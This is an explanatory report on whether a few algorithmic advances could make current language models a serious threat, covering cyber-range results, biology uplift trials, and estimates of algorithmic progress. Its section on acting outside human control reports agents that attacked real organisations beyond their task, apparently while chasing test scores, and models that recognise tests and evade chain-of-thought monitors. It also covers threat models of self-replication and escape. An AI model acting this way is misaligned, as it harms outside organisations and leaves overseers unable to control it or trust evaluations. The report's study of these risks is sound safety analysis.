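# Could a few algorithmic advances turn current language models into a serious threat?

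## What exactly is being claimed?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and so do "agents", which write software or do office work with little supervision. Much of the public argument about their dangers concerns future models that will need far more chips. Some researchers worry instead that today's models are only one or a few inventions short of catastrophic danger, so that the danger could arrive suddenly and without a much larger training run. Some of these researchers expect the invention to improve language models and others expect it to replace them, and evidence about one version of the claim often has little bearing on another.

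### Training and running a language model

A developer starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, the network processes trillions of words of text, split into small pieces called tokens, and at each point predicts the next token. The training program compares the prediction with the real token and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the prediction more accurate. After enough repetitions, the network has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and a fair amount of reasoning, because all of these help with prediction.

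Post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards to make it more useful or capable. They may show it examples of good answers, or reward it for answers that people prefer. Since 2024 they have also relied heavily on reasoning training, in which the model writes out a long chain of thought before giving an answer that a program can check, such as the result of a calculation. Reinforcement learning then strengthens the habits that led to right answers.

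Then people run the model. Its weights usually no longer change, so it can use what is in the current conversation but carries nothing over into its weights for the next. Developers can still improve a finished model's performance by letting it think for longer or by adding a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, notes or a loop in which to act.

All of this takes arithmetic, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A FLOP count measures the total amount of arithmetic, not its speed. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP (a 4 followed by 24 zeros)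 to train.

### Algorithms, data and hardware

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, split the path from investment to performance into two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget of *b* operations, at a rate that depends on the hardware: *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*). That budget then produces a level of performance *p*, which depends on the algorithm: *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*). Together, *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)). A better chip improves *f*ₕ, and an algorithmic advance improves *f*ₐ. An algorithmic advance can be a new architecture, a new training method or, in a wider sense than Pilz and colleagues give the term, a better way of running the model.

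Data is the third ingredient. The equations assume that there is enough of it, but better data also yields more performance per operation, and from outside a laboratory this looks the same as an improvement in algorithms. A post in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI whose posts give only their authors' views, suggests that most of what people call algorithmic progress may come from better data. "Software progress" is a safer name for the combined effect of better algorithms and better data.

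An advance is usually measured by its compute-efficiency gain, which is how many times as much training compute the old method would need to match the new one. Suppose the old method reaches a certain test score with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new method offers a gain of 2×. A developer can now reach the same score with half the compute, 5 × 10²³ FLOP, or use the full 10²⁴ FLOP to get the better result that the old method would have given at 2 × 10²⁴. Researchers call the 2 × 10²⁴ figure effective compute, the training compute multiplied by the gain. The gain may differ between small and large training runs.

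The measure also assumes that the old method would eventually have reached the same result with enough training. But if a model's weights are frozen after training, no amount of training will give it lasting memories of the work it does next month. An advance that adds a missing ability like this has no obvious multiplier.

Even an ordinary multiplier can have uneven effects. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, a quantitative measure such as accuracy at predicting the next word, from its capabilities, the real-world problems it can solve. Performance rises continuously, while capabilities may appear abruptly. A 2× gain could therefore give an important new capability to a model just below some threshold while barely changing what a model far below it can do.

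### What counts as a serious threat

In this report, a serious threat is an AI system that can cause or greatly assist mass-casualty harm, or act against human control. The harm may come from someone misusing the system, for example to design a biological weapon, or from the system's own behaviour. A system with this ability is a serious threat even if no one has yet been harmed. "Greatly assist" is relative to what the same person could have done with a search engine and a textbook.

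This leaves out much that people reasonably fear from AI. Scher and colleagues also list economic upheaval from rapid automation, mass surveillance and extreme concentrations of power. Those may be grave, but judging them requires different evidence.

The bar for a serious threat is also lower than the bars for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which are often used in its place. AGI usually means AI at human level across all cognitive work, and superintelligence means AI far beyond that level. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, told Big Technology that AGI may need one or two more big breakthroughs, in areas such as memory and continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after release). That is a forecast about general ability rather than danger. A system well short of AGI could greatly assist a bioweapons project, and an AGI under firm human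 control might never act against anyone.

### Four versions of the claim

In the *cheaper* version, a few rich developers already have a dangerous capability, and better algorithms lower its price until many others can afford it. Pilz and colleagues hold this view and call the falling price the access effect. Their example is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because both chips and algorithms had improved. The same improvements also let developers with the largest budgets build more capable models, which they call the performance effect. Dangerous capabilities should therefore appear first at large developers and spread afterwards. This version includes a warning period, and the disagreement is about how long it lasts.

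In the *missing piece* version, an existing model lacks one ability that would make it much more dangerous. Seth Herd, a former computational neuroscientist, compares current models to people who have no episodic memory and very little ability to plan or control themselves. In *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025), Herd wrote that adding memory "might be a route to dangerous AGI soon". By memory he means learning that persists beyond a single session. He thought this required no breakthrough, because developers already had limited versions of the components: summaries of the task so far, searchable stores of past inputs and outputs, and further training on new information.

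In the *replacement* version, a new learning method overtakes language models with little compute, and they never become the main danger. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) expects this of a yet-undiscovered algorithm similar to the human brain's. His claim is not about current language models, but it belongs here because it shares the conclusion that danger could arrive without a giant training run.

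The *feedback* version needs an advance that makes AI good enough at AI research to find the remaining advances itself. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describe a loop in which AI systems take over the research and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. The first step in this loop need not be dangerous on its own.

The best-known count of the missing advances belongs to this last version, although people rarely quote it that way. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. In *Why a research ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement that argues for outlawing research into more powerful algorithms, they write: "It could be one breakthrough. It could be five." They are counting the breakthroughs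 needed to reach AI smart enough to do AI research and build smarter AI. They introduce the numbers by saying that they do not know how many it will take, so one and five are illustrations, not the ends of an estimated range.

Another page, *Could LLMs advance all the way to superintelligence?*, calls it unclear whether language models will get there and adds that other approaches may succeed soon even if language models do not. It discusses language models because they are what currently works. It also says that an old objection, that such models could think only in a single pass, lost its force once developers trained models to write and review long chains of reasoning.

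The book's fictional AI, Sable, illustrates what "a few advances" might mean. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion note to a video retelling, lists how Sable differs from today's models. Sable has a human-like long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of English, and performs better the more machines it runs on at once. The video's makers dropped all three differences, partly for simplicity, and remarked that more capable versions of existing technology might be enough for a risky scenario, in which case no further breakthroughs would be needed.

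### The argument as premises

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Current models are near a dangerous level.
2. One or a few advances could cover the remaining distance.
3. This could happen fast, without a much larger training run.
4. Warning and defence would lag behind.

Not every version needs every premise. Nearness matters most to the missing piece version, because adding a memory produces a dangerous agent only if the system is already close to competent. Herd himself judged in April 2025 that the incompetence of agents was the main obstacle at that time. The replacement version doesn't need the nearness premise, because Byrnes's algorithm would start from random numbers. The weakness of language models is therefore no reassurance. Byrnes made this point in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (2023, updated 2026) against people who treat doubts about language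 models as a refutation of AI risk. The feedback version requires models to be near a different target, skill at AI research, which a model might reach while remaining of little use to a terrorist.

The second premise is hard to test because "breakthrough" has no fixed size. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), lists the transformer (the architecture behind today's language models) in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and long chains of thought in 2024. At that pace, five more advances would take over a decade, but one might take a couple of years. For an advance as large as the transformer, he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a wait that has already lasted *a* years will end within the next *t* years with probability *t*/(*a* + *t*). Nine years have passed since 2017, so the chance is 50% within nine more years and 3/(9 + 3), or 25%,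 within three. The rule is mostly a disciplined way of stating ignorance, and it doesn't address whether the next such advance would be dangerous. It does count against the inference that the danger is far off because it requires a new paradigm. A proper test of the premise would name the missing ability, as Herd does, and examine what happens when developers supply it.

Scher and colleagues distinguish steady progress, in which the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, from occasional jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the requirement 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of steady progress. Alexander suggests the next jump might take effect sooner than the transformer did, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went on scaling up, and the large data centres now exist. Byrnes expects a sudden jump but concedes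 that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with extreme profit potential. Many ideas also look good in small experiments and fail in large ones, according to the post in Epoch AI's newsletter, so developers may have to use a lot of compute just to learn which ideas work.

Yudkowsky and Soares go furthest here. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* they describe their story as an especially slow scenario, call a direct leap to superintelligence by self-improvement "entirely plausible", and compare such a leap to the news of the Hiroshima bomb on 6 August 1945. The comparison supports their claim less than it seems to, because the bomb surprised the world but not the people who had spent years and vast sums building it.

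That distinction also matters for the last premise, because a developer may have warning long before anyone else does. Pilz and colleagues think leading developers could use the time between an advance's discovery and its spread for defence, using their stronger models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt that this would work in biotechnology, where attack may be much easier than defence. Scher and colleagues think that even in computer security there would be a period when AI can attack systems that nobody has yet hardened.

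Some advances could also weaken existing safeguards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026) argues that present safety measures have a last-mover advantage, which continual learning would remove. Developers can now shape a model's behaviour shortly before release and expect its weights to stay fixed. A model that kept learning from its work could drift after release, and earlier tests would no longer describe the system people are using.

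The fourth premise is still a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion. Lawfare's review of their book calls its central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system. A model could meet the definition of a serious threat even if the first two questions remained unanswered.

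## How close are current language models to being a serious threat?

The evidence that current models are near a dangerous level is much stronger for hacking than for biology. By late 2026 the strongest models could break into a well-protected simulated company network without human help. Nobody has shown that a language model makes a novice much more likely to produce a biological weapon, but the main experiment on this used models that are now more than a year old. AI agents have also attacked real organisations that their operators did not intend them to target, which is the closest models have come so far to acting against human control.

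### Breaking into computer networks

The clearest measurements come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that often tests models before their release. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for models to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results for two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts in April 2026.

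The results then improved without a new release. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later checkpoint, or version, of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. It had finished 2 of 10 in an earlier test, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

These networks were easy targets because they were small, nobody was defending them, and a model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI said in April that it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

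AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had solved it. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that an infrastructure fault did not cut short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did not finish any of its runs.

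AISI gave the models only the goal. They formed hypotheses about how the systems worked, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

Several conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from assisting with attacks. A setup mistake let the models reach internal systems from the start, though without login credentials. The machines had automated protection, but no security team was watching, and an important Windows defence was off for technical reasons. The network was smaller and tidier than a real company's.

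AISI nevertheless calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", in a blog post quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A larger budget, a better scaffold or a human partner might improve it. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh, a senior official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it can evade a capable security team. But Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks on their own.

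OpenAI also rates its own models, using a Preparedness Framework with two danger levels, High and Critical. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model it rated Critical for cyber. GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, received the same rating in November. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that in a company test based on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GPT-6.2 Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used systems. Despite the Critical ratings, no model beat a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges went unsolved.

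Criminals and other attackers already use AI, though less impressively than these tests might suggest. *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (IBTimes UK) reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers connect models to ordinary hacking tools through scaffolds, which the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks. They exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but they worked faster, more persistently and more cheaply. In late November an attack hit the UK's Department for Work and Pensions. Officials took its online welfare and pension services down as a precaution, but payments continued. *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* (Martin, 2026) notes that the prime minister called the attack AI-enabled without explaining what the AI had done.

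None of this comes close to mass casualties. An attacker could kill many people by disabling hospitals, water or power and keeping them down. The closest AISI test is Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, which the later checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts. That range had no defenders either. The models have much of the hacking skill such an attack would need, but nobody has tested whether it is enough to cause deaths on that scale.

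### Helping someone make a biological weapon

Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel weapons. By mid-2026 it was treating its strongest models as past the lower threshold but not the higher. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical.

These ratings are partly precautions. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Such caution can be sensible, but it is not proof that the danger exists.

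The most direct evidence is a randomized trial from mid-2025, in which 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks in a physical laboratory, with or without help from language models. The primary endpoint was completing the whole workflow, which 5.2% of the people with models did, against 6.6% of those without. This is somewhat reassuring, because models that score well on written biology questions might have helped novices much more in the laboratory.

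This result is only limited reassurance, though. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial this small could easily have missed even a doubling of the success rate. The participants also used models from mid-2025. Developers have since released several generations that are better at long technical tasks, and there is no comparable trial of a 2026 model. The result is evidence about how much the older models helped those participants over that period, and can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra would be equally unhelpful.

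Tests of the newer models do not show a sudden jump in biology like the one seen in hacking. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before release and found it highly capable, but with "mixed changes relative to earlier models rather than a distinct step change". SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also describes a more worrying finding about safeguards. With OpenAI's external filters off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused all such requests, and versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout.

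Evaluations of OpenAI's models are starting to cover more of the scientific process. In one of its own evaluations, OpenAI tests whether a model can predict the outcomes of 21 unpublished experiments. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes another, from the outside organisation Sequitur Research, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and design checks on its work. But the simulation leaves out the manual work on which the novices in the 2025 trial mostly failed.

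### Acting outside human control

A model that acted against human control would need to work alone for long periods. Researchers measure this ability by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. For example, AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that these cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Horizons grow almost threefold in a year at the slower pace and almost sixfold at the faster one. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

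It is hard to say how far they beat them, because the tests have too few difficult tasks. The longest task in AISI's collection takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited how much text it could process. METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons mainly on software work, has the same problem. In May 2026 it estimated that an early version of Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate, and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

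The ceiling makes it hard to tell steady progress from a jump. *The AI Security Landscape*, by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, argues that today's cyber capabilities follow a longstanding trend and were not unexpected. That may be right about the trend, but AISI, which tracks it closely, still expected Zero Energy to remain unsolved for much longer than it did. A steady rise in an average score can give little warning of when models will solve a particular task.

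Completing long tasks is only one part of autonomy. To escape human control permanently, a model would probably have to copy itself to computers that its developer cannot switch off. It would need to get access to them, move its weights and keep the copies running. AISI tests models for the abilities that self-replication requires. A model that passed each test separately might still be unable to do everything in sequence while people tried to stop it, and a time horizon measured on software tasks doesn't measure that ability either.

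In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests.

In an incident of its own, AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. The agents had been told to attack three simulated environments, and AISI had given them live internet access to download tools, according to OpenAI. In a small number of runs, they used that access against real systems. AISI called the behaviour "possible, sustained, and new", but knew of no resulting real-world harm.

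These cases show that current agents can attack outsiders nobody told them to attack. They are weaker evidence that the agents wanted independence. All had instructions to hack something, and METR thought the agents at Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. But a break-in does the same harm to a company whether the agent wants a higher test score or independence. People regained control in these cases. AISI paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring, and it had resumed most of its work by the time it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) in October.

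Newer models do not seem less prone to this. In simulations that AISI reported in September, GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

Testing is also becoming less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability before release. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi concludes that such monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters. His conclusion goes further than the published results, since, as he says, monitors that see both the model's reasoning and its actions can still catch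 some sabotage.

### Why a small gain can cross a threshold

Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps, and a single failure can ruin the whole attempt. If a model completes each of *n* steps with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. Two models that perform almost equally well on a test of single steps can therefore have very different success rates on a long task. With 32 steps, a model that is 95% reliable per step succeeds about 19% of the time, and one that is 98% reliable succeeds about 52% of the time.

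AISI's results only loosely fit the assumption that every step is equally reliable. Finishing 3 of 10 attempts at a 32-step task implies a reliability of about 96.3% per step, and 6 of 10 implies 98.4%. If every run ended at its first failure, a model with 96.3% reliability would average 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Either the later steps are harder, or ten runs are too few for the comparison. Real agents can also retry a step, so *p* is best understood as the chance of eventually getting past it.

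Retrying the whole task also raises the chance of success. At 90% reliability per step, a model finishes a 32-step task only 3% of the time, but has about a 29% chance of finishing it at least once in ten attempts. Reliability matters much more to an attacker on a defended network, where a failed attempt may alert people who can stop the next one, than on AISI's ranges, where failure has no consequences.

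Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 might show the same effect. GPT-5.5 scores only three points higher (158.6 versus 155.6) on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Yet it finished The Last Ones three times in ten, while Opus 4.6 never finished it.

A more ordinary explanation is luck. If the two models were equally good, three successes in twenty runs would all come from the same model about one time in five. Another is that GPT-5.5 is better at hacking in particular. It passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level single tasks, according to Digital Watch, while Opus 4.7, the successor to Opus 4.6, passed 48.6%. That difference is large, and it would compound over 32 steps. More training on security work could have produced this advantage. AISI also finds that recent models benefit most from being allowed to process more text, so GPT-5.5 may have made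 better use of a long run.

GPT-5.6 Sol always failed on Zero Energy and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded, a difference that chance cannot explain. This supports the idea that abilities can arrive abruptly. But the test doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better algorithms and how much from more computing power or data, or whether a small algorithmic gain would be enough to cause such a jump.

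### Already dangerous, or still held back?

Some people would object that existing models are already a serious threat, so searching for a missing advance is beside the point. They can point to the Critical ratings, the attacks on real organisations and a UK company network that a model costing a few hundred dollars to run might be able to compromise. The public versions have safeguards, but these can fail, and OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were initially easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra. Ordinary attackers are also using AI more. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

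This objection is strong for cybercrime. But the definition used here requires mass-casualty harm or action against human control, and under that definition the objection depends mostly on the agent incidents. Those agents did act against their operators' wishes, which meets the definition if it is read literally, but not if it is read more strictly to require a system that people could not easily stop. For readers who prefer the literal reading, the rest of the argument is about how much worse things could get.

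Sceptics object that success in a test is weak evidence of danger in the world. An attacker still has to get into a real network and stay ahead of the people defending it. Many of the defences that work against AI are familiar, such as installing updates promptly, exposing fewer systems to the internet and protecting administrators' accounts better. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four well-known ways, including phishing and flaws in public-facing software, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and would have to acquire them without being noticed.

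The sceptics' point is stronger for some targets than for others. Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live company networks, so the test could overstate the danger to a bank with a good security team and understate it for a small firm with old software. In biology, better algorithms would not give anyone a restricted pathogen, but they might make up for a lack of laboratory experience. A repeat of the 2025 trial would have to measure whether current models already do so.

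## How is an algorithmic gain measured, and how fast have gains come?

By most published estimates, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 20 per year. The error bars range from almost no progress to more than a hundredfold per year, and much of the gain probably comes from better data rather than better algorithms. The value of a sudden advance depends only weakly on the exact rate. If someone suddenly made training 10× more efficient, the best models would probably improve about as much as they normally do in seven to ten months.

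### Following one capability as it gets cheaper

The simplest method starts with a fixed level of capability, such as a score of 40 on some test. A researcher lists every model that reached it, in order of release, and keeps only those that needed less training compute than any earlier model on the list. The researcher then plots training compute on a logarithmic scale against release date and fits a straight line. If the line falls from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP in a year, the compute-efficiency gain is 10× a year.

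Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes an early measurement. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 popular image classifiers and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, or by half every 16 months. The measured gain depends on the performance level chosen, though. Better algorithms seem to matter little at an easy level, because older methods can reach it with a bit more compute. At a hard level, older methods might need enormous amounts of compute, so better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the progress.

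Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applied the method to language models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher measured capability with an index that averages ten benchmarks, then estimated how fast the compute needed to reach each of twelve levels on the index fell. The rates ranged from 2× a year at one level to about 30,000× at another, with a median of 16×. The 60× in the title is a weighted average on a logarithmic scale, rounded up from 57×.

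One level raises that average a great deal. Its rate of 30,000× rests on six record-holders from just seven months of 2025, and without it the same weights give about 25×. A critic on the forum LessWrong suspected that the high figures came from Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, two models widely thought to have used a lot of compute for their capabilities. Scher reran the analysis without them and got 44× for the average and still 16× for the median. The critic accepted this but still distrusted a method whose results vary so widely. Scher's own forecast for the following year was 20×, well below the figure in the title, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

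All of these numbers measure catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match something a model has already done. Frontier progress is the improvement that better algorithms bring to the most capable models. It is harder to measure because it depends on how well a model trained with an old method would have performed with far more compute than anyone used at the time.

Catch-up progress tends to be faster. Followers know that the goal is possible and may have heard how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, which means training a model that is smaller or needs less compute on the outputs of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with about 3% of the training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30×. But this calculation leaves out the compute used to train BERT, which DistilBERT depended on. Distillation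 reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but doesn't improve the best model. A catch-up rate of 20× therefore matters a great deal for how fast a dangerous ability could spread, but it doesn't measure how fast algorithms make new abilities possible.

### Fitting a formula to many models

The other method uses all the models at once and tries to separate the effect of compute from the effect of time. Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They started from a known scaling law for a model's average error in predicting text, *L*:

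*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* is the number of tokens in the training data, and *E* is the error that no amount of training removes. The other letters are constants. The researchers then replaced *N* and *D* with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the date, as if later models had more weights and more training text than they really did. They fitted the formula to 231 models. According to Epoch AI's summary, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or roughly 3× a year. The original 95% interval was 5 to 14 months, which is 1.8× to 5.3× a year. A later recalculation with updated data widened the yearly range to between 1.5× and 64×.

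Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a simpler formula. They first combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, *C*, by the same approach that Epoch AI uses for the ECI. They then related it to training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*

The slope *k* is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute adds. The intercept *b* represents software quality and rises as algorithms and data improve.

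To find *k*, the researchers needed models that differed in compute but not in software. They used three families of Meta's Llama models, assuming that each family shared one training recipe across several sizes, and got an average *k* of 0.168. They could then calculate *b* for any other model from its capability and its compute. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. A newer model with a higher *b* needs less compute to reach the same *C*, and setting the two capabilities equal gives the saving:

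*F*(old) / *F*(new) = exp(Δ*b* / *k*) = exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

This is a gain of 6× a year. Because *k* is in an exponent, small errors in it change the estimated gain a lot. The Llama 2 family alone gives a *k* of 0.20 and a gain of 4×, while Llama 3.1 alone gives 0.12 and 20×. With statistical error included, the estimate ranges from 1× to 50×.

Other reasonable choices change the estimate just as much. When Ho and colleagues estimated *k* from all their models instead of from single families, they got 2.7× a year. This is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better software, so the method attributes some of the software's effect to compute. When they fitted compute and date in one regression, they got 20×. Tracking the cheapest model at fixed levels of capability gave a median of about 10×. All four results come from the same benchmark data, so most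 of the differences among them come from the method.

### The estimates side by side

Three other estimates of the yearly gain often come up in this debate. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) fitted their own statistical model and got 3× a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that the rate was "maybe ~4x/year", without giving a method. Anson Ho reviewed the literature, including two of his own papers, in a 2026 post for Epoch AI's newsletter and guessed 10× a year with post-training included. He added that his number could easily change.

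| Estimate | Gain per year | Interval | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 1.5×–64× (95%) | Error in predicting text, pretraining only, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6× | 1×–50× across Llama families | Benchmark scores of the most capable models, distilled ones excluded |
| Ho and colleagues, fixed levels | 10× | 2×–400× across levels | Least compute to reach a past capability |
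| Ho and colleagues, single regression | 20× | 7×–40× (95%) | Benchmark scores explained by compute and date |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3× | 2×–40× (95%) | Mostly pretraining |
| Scher, median | 16× | 2×–30,000× across levels | Catch-up progress, including some post-training |
| Scher, best guess | 20× | 2×–200× (80%) | Catch-up progress over the next year |
| Amodei | 4× | none | Informal, seems to include hardware efficiency |
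| Anson Ho, best guess | 10× | 2×–50× (80%) | All training, including post-training |

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether some developers are better than others. For 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, they used each model's compute, release period and developer to explain its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Advances shared by the whole field produced a 7.5× gain between the earliest period and the latest, or roughly 3.5× a year, since the midpoints of those periods are about 1.6 years apart. But the full gain had already appeared by the middle period, so by this measure shared progress had stalled by the end.

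The differences between developers were much larger. After accounting for compute and date, the most efficient developer, Nvidia, got about 61 times as much out of each operation as the typical small developer, with Microsoft just behind. Even within one company, a model near the top of the efficiency range could be 41 times as efficient as one near the bottom. But training compute at the frontier grew nearly 5,000-fold, which outweighed everything else. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to scale.

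That conclusion is less solid than it looks. The 5,000-fold growth in compute is measured from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate. The growth would be considerably smaller if the comparison started with OpenAI's GPT-4, which came out before Llama 2 and was stronger and probably much larger. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which were a large part of recent progress. Ho and colleagues split the gains more evenly between compute and software. In their units, frontier models improved by 0.55 a year, and better software alone would have added about 0.30 of that.

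In both studies, software matters a lot below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among the major developers.

### Why the numbers diverge

Researchers have very few data points, so one unusual model can greatly change a trend line drawn through three or four record-holders. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

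Many of the data points also lack a published figure for training compute, because developers of closed models rarely release one. Researchers either estimate it or leave the model out, and Scher's analysis omits OpenAI's o1 for this reason. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, Scher's line for that level should start lower and fall less steeply.

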